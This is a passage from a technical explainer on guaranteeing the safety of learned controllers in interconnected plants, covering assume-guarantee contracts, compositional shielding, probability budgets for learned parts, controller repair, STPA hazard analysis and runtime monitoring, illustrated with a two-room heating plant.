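The guarantees for the two rooms depend on each other, so together they may not prove that either room stays warm. For example, "room 1 stays above 15 °C if room 2 does" and "room 2 stays above 15 °C if room 1 does" are both true of a building where both rooms are at 5 °C.

Circular reasoning is sound if each guarantee depends only on what the other parts have already done, and if the plant starts in a safe state. Suppose each heater's contract limits it to 2 kW at the next step if the other heater has drawn at most 2 kW at every step so far. Both heaters start at zero, so both comply at step 1, and therefore at step 2, and so on. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) applies the same induction to continuous time, extending the guarantees from one short interval to the next. But if both heaters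 restart at 3 kW after a power cut, the induction has no valid starting point, so neither contract guarantees anything.

In continuous time there may be no "next step". *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns that separate contracts may then fail to guarantee anything about the whole. For example, suppose two quantities start at zero and obey

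$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = \sqrt{x_2}, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \sqrt{x_1}$$

Each quantity stays at zero for as long as the other does. But $x_1 = x_2 = t^2/4$ also satisfies both equations, and in that solution both quantities leave zero at the same time, so neither part breaks its contract first. This can happen because the square root has infinite slope at zero. A finite Lipschitz constant, which limits how sharply each part responds to the other, rules it out.

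Guarantees that something will eventually happen are harder still. If each heater's contract requires it to release the boiler only after the other heater does, both can wait forever without violating their contracts. The method in *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) allows such goals to depend on one another but prevents circular dependencies.

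### Shields for several learners

A contract for a learner has to hold for policies that training hasn't produced yet. A shield makes this possible because it limits the available actions regardless of the policy. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) avoids circular reasoning by putting the learners in order, so that each shield may rely only on guarantees from shields earlier in the order.

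This approach was tested on a simulated line of ten cars, nine with learned controllers, where every gap had to stay between 0 and 200 metres. A car in the middle can't guarantee a safe gap if the car behind might hit it, because a collision would leave it unable to move. The last car's shield therefore comes first and guarantees that the car won't hit the one in front. The next car's shield assumes that guarantee and adds its own, and so on up the line.

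Computing one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine cars could use the same design. Brorholt and colleagues also tried to compute a single shield for a line of three cars, but the calculation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. Computing separate shields for a simulated chemical plant with ten storage units took less than a second. For one of those units, the guarantee that it would never run empty depended on the assumption that the units supplying it would never run empty either.

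The shielded cars had no safety violations in evaluation. The best policy from a standard method without shields kept the cars closer together, which was the goal of the task, but at the risk of crashing. However, the shields guarantee only safe gaps. Even if every contract held, the line could still be string unstable, meaning that a slowdown grows from car to car.

Some plants have no suitable order. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows circular assumptions and certifies all the contracts together. Suppose each heater can run at 1 or 3 kW, so the 4 kW boiler is overloaded only if both run at 3 kW. If heater 1's shield has to be safe whatever heater 2 does, it can never allow 3 kW, and the same is true for heater 2's shield. If heater 2's contract keeps it at 1 kW, heater 1 can safely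 use 3 kW.

To certify a set of contracts, their software searches for a group of states where each learner has at least one permitted action and every combination of permitted actions satisfies all the contracts and leads to a state in the group. If the plant starts in that group, the induction holds for all the learners at once.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six small simulated tasks with two or three learners each. In three of the tasks, purely local shields couldn't enforce the chosen safety rule. The software went through up to 12,001 candidate sets of contracts for a task and certified at most 390. During training, a selection program tried different certified sets and favoured those that earned more reward. In the two-room plant, the choice of set would matter to the people in room 2, because a contract that always keeps their heater at 1 kW protects the boiler but leaves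 them cold on a freezing morning.

### A budget for failure

Sometimes a learned part is very likely to succeed but not certain to. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) describes how to divide a required probability of success among several learned parts, and *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the method and its experiments. Each part has a set of states where it may start, a set where it should finish, a time limit and a required probability of finishing in time. A high-level model represents each part as one step that either succeeds or fails, and is used to determine which parts to use and how reliable each must be.

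Suppose a heating system starts up in five stages, each with its own learned component, and the whole start-up must succeed with probability 0.95. If every stage has the same required probability $p$, then

$$p^5 \ge 0.95, \qquad p \ge 0.95^{1/5} \approx 0.99$$

With 0.95 for each stage, the start-up would succeed only 77% of the time.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the stages fail independently, but correlated failures don't necessarily make the total worse. If each of the five stages fails on 1% of days, the start-up fails on at most 5% of days. It reaches that maximum when no two stages fail on the same day, and the figure drops to 1% when they all fail on the same days.

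Average success rates can hide when correlated failures happen. Suppose one day in 20 is freezing, each stage succeeds 80% of the time on those days, and no stage fails on other days. Each stage still averages 99%, and the start-up succeeds on 97% of all days. But on freezing days, when people most need the heating, it succeeds only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the time.

Neary and colleagues' theorem deals with this by requiring each part to reach its target from every permitted starting state. If those states include freezing days, the target of 0.99 isn't met. Meeting the target on average over starting states would not be enough, because one part might always hand over in a state where the next part does badly.

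Correlated failures do more damage when one part is supposed to back up another. If a controller and its cut-out each fail 1% of the time, they fail together 0.01% of the time if their failures are independent, but 1% of the time if the same causes always make both fail.

The main experiment used 12 learned parts to cross the rooms of a simulated labyrinth, some of which contained lava. The whole route had to succeed with probability 0.95. The high-level model first chose a short route past the lava, which required one part to succeed with probability 0.97. That part reached only 0.88 after 500,000 training steps, so no combination using it could meet the overall target. The model then set new targets for the parts on a longer route without lava, and the system met the overall target after more training. If no route had worked, the designers would have had to accept a lower probability, allow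 more training or divide the task further.

Training the parts took fewer than 2 million steps, while a single learner needed about 30 million. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because they gave the divided system the start and finish of each part. In a later test with four labyrinths built from the same six rooms, the last labyrinth needed no new training.

The theorem requires proven lower bounds, but the experiments used estimates from 300 trial runs per part. A part with a true success rate of 98% would score 99% or better in about one in seven such tests. For rare hazards, showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million runs takes about 3 million runs without a failure. The parts of the labyrinth also run one at a time, so the method doesn't directly cover two heaters that run together.

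### Repairing a part that fails its check

Retraining a part after it fails a safety check can introduce new failures, because retraining can change the part's actions in every state. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes only selected actions. The controllers divide the possible states into cells and take one fixed action in each. The software calculates every state the plant might reach, with some margin for uncertainty. If any of those states is unsafe, the software works backwards until it finds a step where a different action would keep the plant safe. It then changes the action in the cells concerned and checks again.

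The software repaired simulated controllers for adaptive cruise control, docking a spacecraft and driving a car. When it was given only the requirement that the cars must not collide, it repaired the cruise controllers in about 19 seconds each and changed about 13% of the cells. Another method, which retrained neural networks with the same information, produced no controller that was safe in every test run.

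The driving controller had caused no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible one after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough to certify the controller. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the danger was too rare to appear in the 1,000 runs or the analysis was too conservative.

The certificates depend on assumptions too. The cruise control certificate assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so it no longer applies if that car brakes.

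| Work | Size of the system | Basis for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Brorholt and colleagues | 9 learned cars, or 10 chemical storage units | Proof for a simplified model with a finite number of states |
| Adalat and colleagues | 2 or 3 learners | Proof for a simplified model with a finite number of states |
| Neary and colleagues | 12 learned parts, one active at a time | Theorem applied to estimates from trial runs |
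| Kresse and colleagues | One controller at a time, with few state variables | Calculation of all reachable states |

None of these systems is close in size to a refinery or a national grid.

### Hazard analysis from the whole downwards

Contracts and proofs can't protect against a hazard that nobody has written down. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method developed by Nancy Leveson, looks for such hazards by starting with the whole plant. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury or a ruined boiler, and the plant conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of every controller, including the people, with its commands and feedback. For each command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

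| Kind of unsafe control action | Example in the two-room plant |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | Heater 1 doesn't reduce its power after the boiler has run at full output for hours |
| A command creates a hazard | Heater 1 takes 2.5 kW on the freezing morning while room 2 is at 10 °C |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The supervisor raises both setpoints at once, so the heaters request 6 kW |
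| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | Heater 1 stays at full power after heater 2 has tripped, until its own cut-out trips |

Finally, the analysts ask why each of these might happen. Heater 1 might take 2.5 kW on the freezing morning because room 2 appears in neither its reward nor its inputs. The remedy could be a new reward term, a limiter or an extra assumption in a contract. Analysts can do most of this before training, because they need to know what the learned component can command but not how its policy works.

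Testing heater 1 separately would not reveal this hazard, because taking 2.5 kW earns it a perfect score. STPA's categories also fit the accidents described earlier. On flight 1951, for example, the autothrottle's command to cut the engines to idle for landing came too early. But fitting an accident into a category afterwards is much easier than predicting it.

Evidence that STPA finds such problems in advance is encouraging, though much of it comes from people who developed or use the method. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson describes an assessment of the American missile defence system that found so many previously unidentified ways a missile could be launched by accident that deployment was delayed for months. Comparisons with older methods, which start from the failure of individual components, often report that STPA finds additional problems, especially in software. But finding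 more hazards doesn't prove that a plant will have fewer accidents, and STPA doesn't estimate how likely each hazard is. Analysts can also miss problems, as the automated search for feature interactions in self-driving software showed.

### Tests of the connected plant

Integration tests check whether the connected parts behave as the analysis predicts. One test switches off each loop in turn while the others keep running. In the plant with cross-effects of 1.2, this would quickly reveal heater 1's dependence on loop 2. Engineers should also hold each actuator at its limit, which takes its loop out of service too. A plant with 20 loops has more than a million combinations of loops on and off, so in practice engineers can test only those with one or two loops off.

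Abrupt setpoint changes can reveal competition for shared equipment. On the mild day, suppose both rooms are at 15 °C and the supervisor raises room 1's setpoint to 20 °C. Heater 1 takes 3 kW and heater 2 needs only 0.5 kW, so the boiler stays within its 4 kW limit. The same is true if only room 2's setpoint rises. If both setpoints rise together, the heaters request 6 kW, and a boiler that divides its output equally between them runs at full power for about four hours.

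After retraining one component, engineers should keep the others fixed and retest the whole plant, because a better score on $r_1$ is little evidence about room 2. If they retrained both heaters at once, it would be hard to tell which policy was responsible for a change in the results.

Once the plant is running, a monitor can check whether the contracts' assumptions still hold. For heater 1, the monitor needs the outdoor temperature, the status of loop 2 and the heat available from the boiler. Like an interlock, it also needs a thermometer separate from the controller's.

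If an assumption fails, the monitor should switch heater 1 to a controller whose contract still applies and alert any other part that relied on heater 1's guarantee. How quickly it must do this depends on the system. A minute's delay does little harm in a room that takes hours to cool, but a car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres for every second of delay. The available sensors cannot monitor some assumptions, such as those about how drivers behave behind the learned cars on Interstate 24.
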